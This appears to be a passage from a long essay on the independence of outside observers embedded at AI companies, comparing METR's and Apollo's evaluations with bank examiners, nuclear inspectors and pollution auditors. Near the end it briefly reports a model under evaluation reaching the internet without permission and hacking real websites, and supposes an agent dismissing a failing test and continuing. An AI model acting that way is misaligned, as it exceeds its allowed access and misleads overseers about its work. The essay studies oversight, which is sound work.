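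Byrne replied on the same day. In his letter, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asks for a confidential copy by December 11. He grants that there is a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argues that a company can still show them to a parliamentary committee in private. He seems to be right. Anthropic's stated worry is that other developers will learn something, and they wouldn't learn it from a confidential copy unless somebody leaked it. The company could correctly reply that every additional reader makes a leak more likely, but committee members have no obvious use for an estimate of algorithmic progress.

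Byrne argues that his committee needs evidence to judge the risks for itself. Anthropic's broad agreement with METR can't replace that evidence, because agreement from the company under assessment is not verification. The *Challenger* commission had the power to demand NASA's papers, but Anthropic has treated Byrne's first letter as a request it was free to decline.

### How independent was METR?

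METR did not take Anthropic's money, but it depends on the company in other ways. It has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have also provided the access and tokens that an evaluator needs to study unreleased models. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can't know whether this ever led anyone to soften a sentence, and the writer might not be sure either.

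One member of the team also had a more personal conflict, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. An organisation can do little more than that after the fact. The same thing could happen again, because few people can assess a frontier model and the companies want to hire them.

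The best evidence for METR's independence is that it published a judgment Anthropic had reason to dislike. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had read both the private and public versions of the Risk Report, which differed in how confidently they described the extent to which AI had sped up the company's research.

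Anthropic could have tried to redact the figures behind this disagreement, but the disagreement itself was published. So in at least one instance, Anthropic's right to redact did not keep an awkward conclusion from the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether METR chose not to draw other such conclusions.

METR has also guarded against a company changing its report after the review. For Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences between them. It promised another update if Anthropic's final public wording changed in a way that affected METR's opinion. This safeguard is modest, but an evaluator's approval means little if the company can change the text afterwards.

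METR's work inside Anthropic depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic chose its evaluator, decided what METR could see, dropped one of the planned checks and made the final decision on what was confidential. Unlike bank supervisors who work inside the banks they examine, METR relies on an agreement rather than legal powers. However, METR has told the public about the dropped check, the job offer and the redactions, and without the agreement there would have been no outside estimate. These are reasons to keep the arrangement while trying to strengthen its terms.

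### Accenture, Apollo and the rule about conversations

METR is no longer the only outsider in this position. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and with the consulting firm Accenture on what Anthropic calls embedded evaluation. In October, Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face and several other organisations.

METR has published a brief investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, covering how AI agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In early December, its home page featured no similar investigation of an incident at Anthropic, though the page may not list all of METR's work.

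Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

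In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes these agreements and thinks the four organisations are good choices. But he argues that access to selected models and records for particular assessments falls short of what Altman promised. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

Apollo's terms are the most interesting for anyone who hopes to do fieldwork at an AI company. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish information based on discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest,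 Apollo can say so and explain what difference that makes.

This rule is defensible for an evaluator, because employees misremember things and pass on rumours. Becker also gave less weight to hearsay. If an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week in the summer, the researcher should be able to check this in the logs, and a careful one would want to do so before publishing even without the rule.

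An ethnographer working under the same rule would lose much of her material. She studies what people say to each other as well as whether it is true, and a lot of what they say leaves no independent record. If the logs showed that the monitor had been off, she could report it. But if the engineer also told her that he had raised the problem at two meetings and that his manager had changed the subject, she would need OpenAI's attestation or other proof before she could publish that.

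## How embedded observers lose or keep their independence

Apollo's contract specifies what OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove. An embedded observer can also lose her independence in ways that no contract covers. Regulators have worried about this loss of independence, known as capture, for decades because bank examiners and nuclear inspectors spend years inside the companies they check.

### Four routes to capture

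Suppose an observer at an AI company sees a team skip a required safety test because the launch is two days away. Her ties to the company partly determine what happens to that observation.

An embedded observer may depend on a gatekeeper for continued access. If she especially wants to watch the next launch, she may omit an episode that could threaten her access from her interim report, intending to cover it later. Her reporting is then milder and later than it should be, even if every sentence in it is true.

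Money can distort an embedded observer's verdict. If the company pays her, or if she hopes to work there next year, she has a reason to call a skipped test a minor exception, even if nobody offers her a bribe.

Friendship and shared assumptions can distort an observer's notes. After six months of lunches with people who think a safety test is useless, she may not write down an incident involving that test. She wouldn't notice the omission, and someone reviewing her notes later would have no sign of it.

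If the company controls publication, it may remove an embedded observer's accurate account of a skipped test as confidential. An observer who expects this may not spend a week documenting the episode.

A remedy for one threat to an observer's independence often does little for the others. An observer paid by an outside fund can still become friends with the staff she studies, and moving her to another company after a year doesn't give her the right to publish.

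### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why the bank's supervisors had missed the risks that led to the financial crisis. According to ProPublica, Beim could ask anyone at the New York Fed any question, on the condition that the results stay secret.

Beim's 27-page report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their bosses, and layers of review that turned sharp findings into a mild consensus. Some staff stationed at a bank acted as gatekeepers against specialists from their own agency. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused. He gave the report to Dudley and never heard from him about it again. The report became public only in 2011, when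 a commission investigating the crisis released it among hundreds of other documents. Beim thought secrecy had let his team hold nothing back, which is a real advantage, but for about two years it also kept outsiders from asking the New York Fed what it had done about his findings.

Beim had recommended hiring outspoken experts, and in October 2011 the New York Fed hired one, Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience helping banks follow regulations. She joined its team inside Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw there, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings.

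Her main task was to establish whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She concluded that it didn't. Michael Silva, who led the team and had earlier helped Beim with his inquiry, spent much of a 40-minute meeting trying to get her to say that Goldman had at least the basic pieces of one. She offered to submit her finding and let her superiors overrule it, but she wouldn't change it herself. Silva fired her a week later, seven months after she had started.

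The tapes also cover a deal in which Goldman agreed to hold some shares for Santander, a Spanish bank, so that Santander would look stronger to its regulators. Silva called it "legal but shady". After the team had questioned Goldman about it, one examiner worried that pressing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. The law already required Goldman to answer the Fed's questions, but his worry had some basis. Goldman itself had told the team about the deal, and examiners can demand only the documents they know to ask for. Legal power therefore reduces an observer's dependence on goodwill but doesn't eliminate it.

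The New York Fed says it fired Segarra for poor performance, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on whether she was right. Silva had found a section on conflicts of interest in Goldman's code of conduct, though two compliance experts whom ProPublica consulted thought it fell short of the Fed's guidance. Some colleagues found Segarra abrasive, and on the tapes she sometimes cuts people off. Goldman said she had unsuccessfully interviewed for jobs there three times. The recordings are excellent evidence of what her managers said to her, but much weaker evidence of why Silva fired her or how the Fed's teams at other banks behaved.

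Segarra and another examiner who was present said that compliance specialists stationed at other banks had agreed with Segarra's conclusion in April. The objections came mainly from the team inside Goldman and from the Fed's lawyers. This gives some support to discussing findings with colleagues away from the site, although their agreement did not save Segarra's finding because they had no say in the decision.

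Regulators have been slow to examine how the prospect of industry jobs influences their staff. In a 2017 review of the Federal Reserve's safeguards, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Fed did not systematically collect the employment data it needed to apply its own rules on staff who leave for the industry, according to CU Times' *GAO Releases First Regulatory Capture Report, NCUA Report to Follow* (2017). Three years later, GAO found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, had no process for learning where departing examiners were going, so it could not easily tell whose past work to recheck, according to RegReport's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

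The standard way to keep observers from growing too friendly with the people they observe is to rotate them. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency rotate the staff who manage the supervision of large banks every five years. The FDIC doesn't, and it rejected the recommendation in GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) that it start. Rotation doesn't guarantee firm supervision. The Federal Reserve had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank as early as 2018 but took no enforcement action before the bank failed in 2023. GAO attributed part of that delay to a lack of enforceable rules, which rotation would not have fixed.

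### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its resident inspector programme in 1978. Congress soon worried that inspectors would lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant staff. NRC (1999) lists the agency's remedies, which included a limit on the length of a posting, a stronger code of conduct, frequent contact with regional supervisors and at least two inspectors at every operating site. Inspectors live in the communities around the plants, but the NRC discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships.

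Gusterson could hardly have studied Livermore under that rule. The NRC's inspectors do hear from plant employees who want to report a safety problem, so distance doesn't cut them off completely. But employees won't report a problem they have come to see as normal.

The limit on resident inspectors' postings has doubled since the programme's early years. It was five years when GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) evaluated it. GAO thought that periodic moves helped objectivity, but moving was expensive for inspectors, and the NRC was already letting its regional heads recommend extensions. In 1997 NRC staff wrote that the five-year rule "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but they planned to extend the limit to seven years. The NRC kept the longer limit for budget reasons (NRC, 1998). In September 2025 the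 commission raised it to ten years because it was having trouble filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

In 2024 the NRC also relaxed the rule by introducing a process for exceptions to the seven-year limit, while other guidance still treated the limit as absolute. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that such inconsistency could make inspectors appear to have conflicts of interest. The NRC kept the more flexible version, and its staff concluded that the agency had enough other safeguards to detect a loss of objectivity.

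They may be right, but the published evaluations provide little evidence either way. NRC's *Benchmarking* compared the programme, which had 119 inspectors at 57 sites, with similar ones elsewhere. Most of the Department of Energy's representatives stay at one facility for their whole careers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees military nuclear sites, abolished its tour limits in 2022. None of the agencies reported concerns about objectivity, but this is weak reassurance because a captured agency would probably give the same answer.

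The NRC has a yearly measure called "Resident Inspector Objectivity through Diverse Experience". It scored red, the worst rating, for 2025. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes this to the government shutdown. Judging by its name, the measure tracks how much inspectors see of other places rather than whether they still judge their own plant well. The commission has also ordered a later review of the ten-year limit, but it asked about recruitment and retention. A better test of objectivity would compare an inspector's findings in her first and ninth years, or check whether a newcomer at the same plant notices problems her predecessor had stopped reporting.

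### Wagner at Meta

In 2020 Meta and a group of outside academics began a joint study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the US presidential election. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, joined that June as the project's rapporteur. His job was to watch the collaboration and say publicly whether Meta was steering it. By 2023 he had observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews, and he could read emails, drafts, the project's governing documents and the journals' reviews. He published his assessment in *Science* as "Independence by Permission", and Hendrix (2023) questioned him about it in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

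Wagner thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy. The academics had the final say on the studies' design and methods and the papers' wording. They took no money from Meta and hired their own publicists, and some were longtime critics of the company. When Meta wanted to release an executive's statement about the findings before the papers came out, the academics objected strongly and the company waited. Meta's leaders were not supposed to see the first four papers until a few weeks before publication.

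Wagner still rejected the project as a model for others. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as fully independent, but he argued that they were independent only because Meta allowed it. Meta paid for the study and could block work on privacy or legal grounds. It also refused to let the academics invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation.

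By refusing Meta's money, the academics also gave up direct access to raw data about users. Outsiders who work with social media companies often get that access by becoming temporary employees. These academics had to rely on Meta's researchers to handle the data, and sometimes watched on a shared screen as the code ran. An observer may therefore have to choose between being paid by a company, as Wu was during an internship, and seeing less of it.

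Wagner also noticed that much depended on asking the right question. Former Meta employees told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team of academics wanted data on who follows whom and understood that they couldn't have it. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have done something with network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding, even though he had access to both sides. He saw possible signs that Meta's researchers held back information about data, but no signs that they did so about methods.

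A company can also influence what the public learns through the order in which papers are finished, without changing their text. Meta's researchers recommended first finishing the experiments that changed people's feeds, which they expected to show the smallest effects. Headlines in July 2023 then suggested that Facebook hadn't ruined politics. But experiments are also quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal, and the academics had agreed to the order.

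Three years of meetings may have made Wagner kinder to the researchers than a stranger would have been. He still published an unwelcome conclusion about the arrangement alongside the project's first results, and the journals had also reviewed the papers.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Segarra and Wagner cases describe pressure on an observer, but they don't show how much better rules would help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested the effect of better rules in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited in three seasons each year, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as $200, less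 than the cost of taking the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They left about half under the old system. For the others, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
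- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than a very clean result. The reforms cut these false reports by 80 percent, to about 6 percent of audits. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

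Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the reformed plants, so the old system's problem was not simply that it attracted dishonest people. The old system also barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. That rotation rule is far stricter than the NRC's limit, but it didn't stop auditors from pleasing the customers who paid them.

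Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't establish how much each one contributed, although they found some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Back-checks need something that a second person can measure again. A second person can often rerun a safety test on an AI model, if the company keeps the model and the test, but can't observe a release meeting again. Randomly assigning evaluators would also be a big change for AI companies, which now choose their own.

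### Consent when the employer lets the observer in

When a chief executive admits an observer, the staff haven't yet agreed to be observed. A junior engineer can turn down an interview, but she can't easily leave her own team's launch meeting, and her manager will see her if she asks the observer to leave. The academics at Meta had approval from their universities' ethics boards and a private one, but such approval doesn't make it easier for an employee to refuse.

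The observer can reduce the pressure to take part by letting people opt out privately. She leaves their remarks out of her notes and never tells the company who opted out. This works better in a department of 200 than in a team of five, where other people's recorded replies may reveal what an omitted remark was. She should also ask for consent again when the work changes, because someone who agreed to be watched during routine testing may feel differently after an accident.

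Confidentiality depends partly on where the observer keeps her notes. If she writes them on a company laptop, the company may be able to read them, whatever she has promised the staff. If she takes them home, the security team has good reason to object. She needs to settle this with the company before she starts and tell the staff what it agreed to. Wagner would go further than a promise and legally protect researchers at social media companies who share data or explain how the company works.

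Segarra recorded regulators without their consent, which gave the public a rare chance to hear them at work. Because they didn't know they were being recorded, they didn't perform for the microphone. But Silva, who came off worst, declined to comment, citing Segarra's appeal and a rule against disclosing confidential supervisory material. An ethnographer who recorded people secretly would be just as unfair to her subjects, and once they found out, other companies would have good reason to turn researchers away.

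### When an observer sees serious danger

An observer shouldn't promise confidentiality without exceptions. Suppose a tester tells her privately that a model gave usable help with growing a dangerous virus, and that his manager left the result out of the release documents. She has promised to keep what he says confidential, but people outside the company may be at risk.

The observer should first check that she has understood the result, since a later test may have overturned it without her knowing. If she is still concerned, she can go to someone at the company who has the authority to stop the release. If that person does nothing and the danger is serious, she has a strong case for going to a regulator or another outside body, even if it breaks her agreement with the company. The tester may lose his job as a result, so she should involve him in the decision if there is time. She will probably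 lose her access, which gives her a selfish reason to decide that the danger isn't serious enough to report.

An embedded observer and the company should agree in advance what counts as serious danger and whom she will tell. Someone with no stake in the study should help her apply the agreement. Reporting danger is less of a problem for an NRC inspector, because his agency's job is to receive such reports. But Segarra also worked for a regulator, and her finding still led to no action. Whoever receives the warning should therefore have to record it, along with any decision to reject it. GAO describes a similar practice at the OCC, which documents disagreements between examiners and their supervisors.

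### Terms of access compared

Gusterson does not appear in the table because no institution let him in, so none could throw him out.

| Case | Who paid | Length | Who could end access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latour at the Salk Institute | Mostly outside fellowships, with a grant from the institute | 22 months | The laboratory | Wrote his own account and showed staff early drafts |
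| Wu at the Foundation | The Foundation, through an internship | Three months | The Foundation | Published his findings without most of the technical material |
| METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic | No payment from Anthropic, but free tokens | 11 weeks | Anthropic | Anthropic could redact anything non-public; METR could disclose that it had |
| Segarra at Goldman Sachs | The New York Fed | Seven months | The New York Fed | Supervisory findings were confidential |
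| NRC resident inspectors | The NRC | Up to ten years, with exceptions | The NRC | The NRC publishes inspection reports |
| Outside academics at Meta | Meta funded the study; the academics took no pay | About three years to the first papers | Meta | Academics controlled the wording; Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds |
| Gujarat auditors, old system | The plant | About three days a year | The plant, by hiring someone else | Report went to the plant and the regulator |
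| Gujarat auditors, reformed system | A central pool | About three days a year | Not the plant | Report went to the plant and the regulator, with back-checks |

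## What observation shows that surveys and documents miss

Even a fully independent observer is worth the trouble only if she learns things that a company's documents and staff surveys leave out. Sociologists have argued for decades about how often that happens, since asking people about their work is much cheaper than watching them do it. AI companies have recently provided some good test cases.

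### "Talk Is Cheap" and its critics

In the 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one business turned them away. Six months later he asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. Jerolmack and Khan (2014) use his study in *Talk Is Cheap* to introduce what they call the attitudinal fallacy, the mistake of inferring how people behave in a real situation from what they say about it.

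LaPiere's comparison was a little unfair, because his question didn't mention that the guests would arrive with a white professor. Jerolmack and Khan also cite a better comparison, by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian. Employers' survey answers suggested that 61.7 percent would call back a hypothetical Black applicant with a criminal record. When such men actually applied, 14.7 percent of employers called them back.

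Jerolmack and Khan don't think that people who misreport their own behavior are usually lying. In the 1950s, factory workers exaggerated how often they went to union meetings when a researcher asked them. He concluded that they had told him how often they pictured themselves going. A safety engineer who says he always questions a suspicious test result may be doing the same thing.

Lamont and Swidler (2014), in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing*, reply that it is too narrow to ask only whether attitudes predict behaviour. People also tell interviewers how they classify others, what they hope for and what they feel, and an observer can't see most of that. Watching someone act doesn't establish why they did it. Some behaviour, such as condom use, is hard to observe at all, so an interview may be the best method available for studying it.

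Lamont and Swidler's most practical argument is that interviewers have more control over whom they compare. Lamont could choose French and American men with matching education and jobs and ask them all the same questions, while an ethnographer has to work with whoever lets her in. Jay MacLeod compared a rebellious group of white teenagers in a housing project with an ambitious group of Black teenagers, and Lamont and Swidler ask what he would have concluded if he had happened to meet ambitious white teenagers and Black gang members. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, adds another common reply, that talk is a kind of action.

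The two sides agree on more than the title *Talk Is Cheap* suggests. Jerolmack and Khan accept interviews as evidence of what people think, and also of how they behave when someone has shown that the answers predict behaviour, as polls do for voting. Lamont and Swidler accept that direct observation is often more accurate. The remaining question is how well interviews support each particular claim. For example, they are much better evidence that testers at a lab feel free to object to a release than that the testers actually object.

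### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People ought to find it easier to report how long their own work took. METR tested this in a 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had contributed to for an average of about five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

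The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. The confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 39 percent longer, but it did not include a speedup.

The slowdown was measured with early 2025 tools and is out of date. METR began another round that August with newer tools and described it in February 2026. With AI, tasks took returning developers about 18 percent less time and new recruits about 4 percent less, though the true effect could have been zero in either group. METR had little confidence in these figures and thought the real gain was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the experiment was losing the tasks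 on which AI probably helped most.

METR's first round supports Jerolmack and Khan, since the developers got even the direction of the effect wrong. But METR learned about the missing tasks by asking people, which supports Lamont and Swidler. An ethnographer would have struggled with the main question, because nobody can see a 19 percent difference by sitting next to a programmer, but she could have seen where the time went. METR used screen recordings for this, which showed developers writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output.

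Anthropic's staff gave a more extreme estimate in October 2026. According to Brinsa, their emoji votes in informal Slack polls said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be right, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day still has to wait for the computers to run them. But anyone who took the polls as a measure of the company's progress would have badly overestimated it.

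### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating the company's research. The model had scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, explains why the survey gave so little evidence.

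The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR called this a significant issue and recommended adding an option for chances below one percent.

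METR's other significant objection to the survey came from the developer trial. It doubted that people could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, particularly when they had to imagine the best someone could get out of a model they had hardly used.

METR considered the survey's remaining problems minor. They included the small sample and the framing. Anthropic told employees at the top of the form that it would use their answers to rule a higher safety level in or out, and it put the crucial question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

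The follow-up would interest an ethnographer most. Five of the 16 participants first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It didn't follow up in the same way with people who had given reassuring answers, some of whom may also have misread the question. One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing reply as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

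METR had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the messages. Becker would have wanted to read the messages themselves, because their wording could help show whether an employee had really changed his mind. An employee who writes "oh, I misread that" has corrected a mistake, while one who answers a manager's third question with "fair enough, I suppose not" may still believe his first answer.

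METR also thought the survey measured the wrong thing. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction. METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

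### Two versions of a Risk Report

By August 2026, Anthropic was treating it as a possible early warning if AI doubled the pace of progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarises the public version of that month's Risk Report. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's caution that "we are less confident in this assessment".

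METR could also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

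Anthropic's public sentence accurately described its central estimate. But someone who read only that sentence couldn't tell whether the company thought the figure was 1.2 or 1.97, and the difference matters a good deal when the threshold is 2. A reader of the private version could see that Anthropic wasn't sure whether it was above or below its own threshold.

The public record also leaves out models that the company never releases. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the released models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump. He thinks this account no longer works once the internal models are included. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment was the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

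METR learned all of this from better documents, not by watching people work. Anyone who wants to know how a company's private estimate differs from its public one should ask for both texts before asking to observe its staff. But METR couldn't tell from the texts how the public wording came about. Perhaps a lawyer removed the sentence about exceeding two, or the writers decided that an uncertain figure would mislead people. An observer who had followed the drafts could have found out.

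### What public ratings can detect

Most people who judge AI companies neither work inside them nor see their internal documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a C+.

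An index like this can show which companies haven't published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and how companies compare with each other and over time. An ethnographer who spent a year at one company might never notice that it lacked a policy all its rivals had. But the panel can't tell whether employees trust the whistleblowing policy or what happened to the last person who used it. If decoupling is common at AI companies, as it was on responsible AI teams, a company could raise its grade by writing better policies without changing how its staff work. The panel could also underrate a company that handles problems well but publishes little.

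Giving satisfactory answers to a questionnaire is only slightly harder when an expert evaluator wrote it. For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee, though it also ran a few tests of its own. That was probably enough for a preliminary view of what the model could do, but it would be very thin evidence about how the company makes decisions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Reviewers who have only the company's report can check its argument for errors, but they have little chance of finding a fact that the company left out.

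Companies can also affect which comparisons the public sees. In METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information. METR acknowledges that it tried not to invite comparisons between the four and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It is reasonable to leave out claims that can't be defended, but readers can't see how many METR left out.

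### What observation is suited to find

An observer has the best chance of adding something where staff have no reason to write a thing down, or a reason not to.

- Exceptions often look like compliance on paper. When the data scientist whom Nahar and colleagues observed skipped the fairness section of a template, the company still had a template with that person's work in it.
- Silence looks like agreement in the minutes, as it did to NASA at the end of the *Challenger* teleconference. An observer in Utah would have known better.
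- An observer can compare how a meeting treats different people. If a senior researcher's doubt leads to a new test and a junior tester's identical doubt leads to the next agenda item, both may appear in the minutes as "concern raised".
- She can follow a doubt until it disappears. Anthropic's five worrying survey answers became none after a round of messages, and METR learned about this only because the company had disclosed part of it and answered questions about the rest.
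- Some work never reaches any record. A researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip certain experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, according to Brinsa. An experiment that nobody runs leaves no file, though a person at the next desk may hear someone decide that it isn't worth the time.

Interviews can uncover some of this too, as that last example shows, if the interviewer asks the right question and the employee remembers.

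### Where observation is weaker

Observation is a poor way to find out how common something is. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work, as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* notes. No ethnographer could watch that many people, but if she saw one team skip a test, she could ask a survey researcher to find out how many others had done it. Her notes would help word the question in terms the staff use.

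Rare events are also hard to observe. Suppose a company has two serious disputes about a release each year, at unpredictable times. An observer who stays for eleven weeks, as METR did at Anthropic, has about a one in three chance of seeing at least one. She may have to reconstruct any she misses from interviews and files, as Vaughan did with *Challenger*.

An ethnographer may miss decisions made in private, however long she stays. For example, two executives can settle a launch date by phone before she watches everyone discuss it in a meeting. Because she was in the room, she may be more confident in her account than an interviewer would be, even though hers is less accurate. Asking each participant afterwards when they first knew the date would be a sensible check.

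Reactivity, the change in people's behavior when they are being observed, usually makes a company look better than it is. Seeing staff skip a test is therefore stronger evidence than seeing them have a careful discussion, because staff who skip a test in front of an observer probably think it's normal.

### When the work is in the logs

AI agents pose a newer problem for observers. Benzinga reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. In the second quarter of 2026, each was contributing about eight times as many lines a day as before, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

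Latour could watch a technician inject a rat, but an observer at an AI company might miss work that an agent does. An engineer might type three sentences of instructions and go to lunch. While he is away, the agent may write a test that fails, classify the failure as unimportant and continue.

Ethnographers can miss incidents that the staff themselves haven't noticed. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that it hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. An ethnographer could have attended every meeting of the team that ran the evaluation without learning about this.

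Trace ethnography is one way to study work that researchers can't watch in a single place. Stuart Geiger and David Ribes named the method in 2011, after studying how Wikipedia deals with vandals. Volunteers who had never met, along with automated programs, would each undo a vandal's edit and leave a standard warning, until an administrator blocked the account. Geiger and Ribes put the edits, warnings and timestamps in order to reconstruct which person or program had done each thing.

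The logs alone weren't enough, because an outsider can't always interpret them. For example, an edit note on Wikipedia might end with "(HG)", which people who know the site recognise as the mark of Huggle, a program that shows volunteers a queue of suspicious edits. Trace ethnographers therefore spend time with the people who use a system, or use it themselves, until they can read a record as a member would. This separates the method from an automated search for unusual entries.

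At an AI lab, a trace ethnographer could use logs to follow one experiment from the engineer's instruction to his approval, including the agent's plan, commands, failed test and summary. If he approved a 2,000-line change forty seconds after it arrived, he probably didn't read it. She should still ask him, because he may have read an earlier copy, or the team may have agreed that another agent would check it, and the log might not record either.

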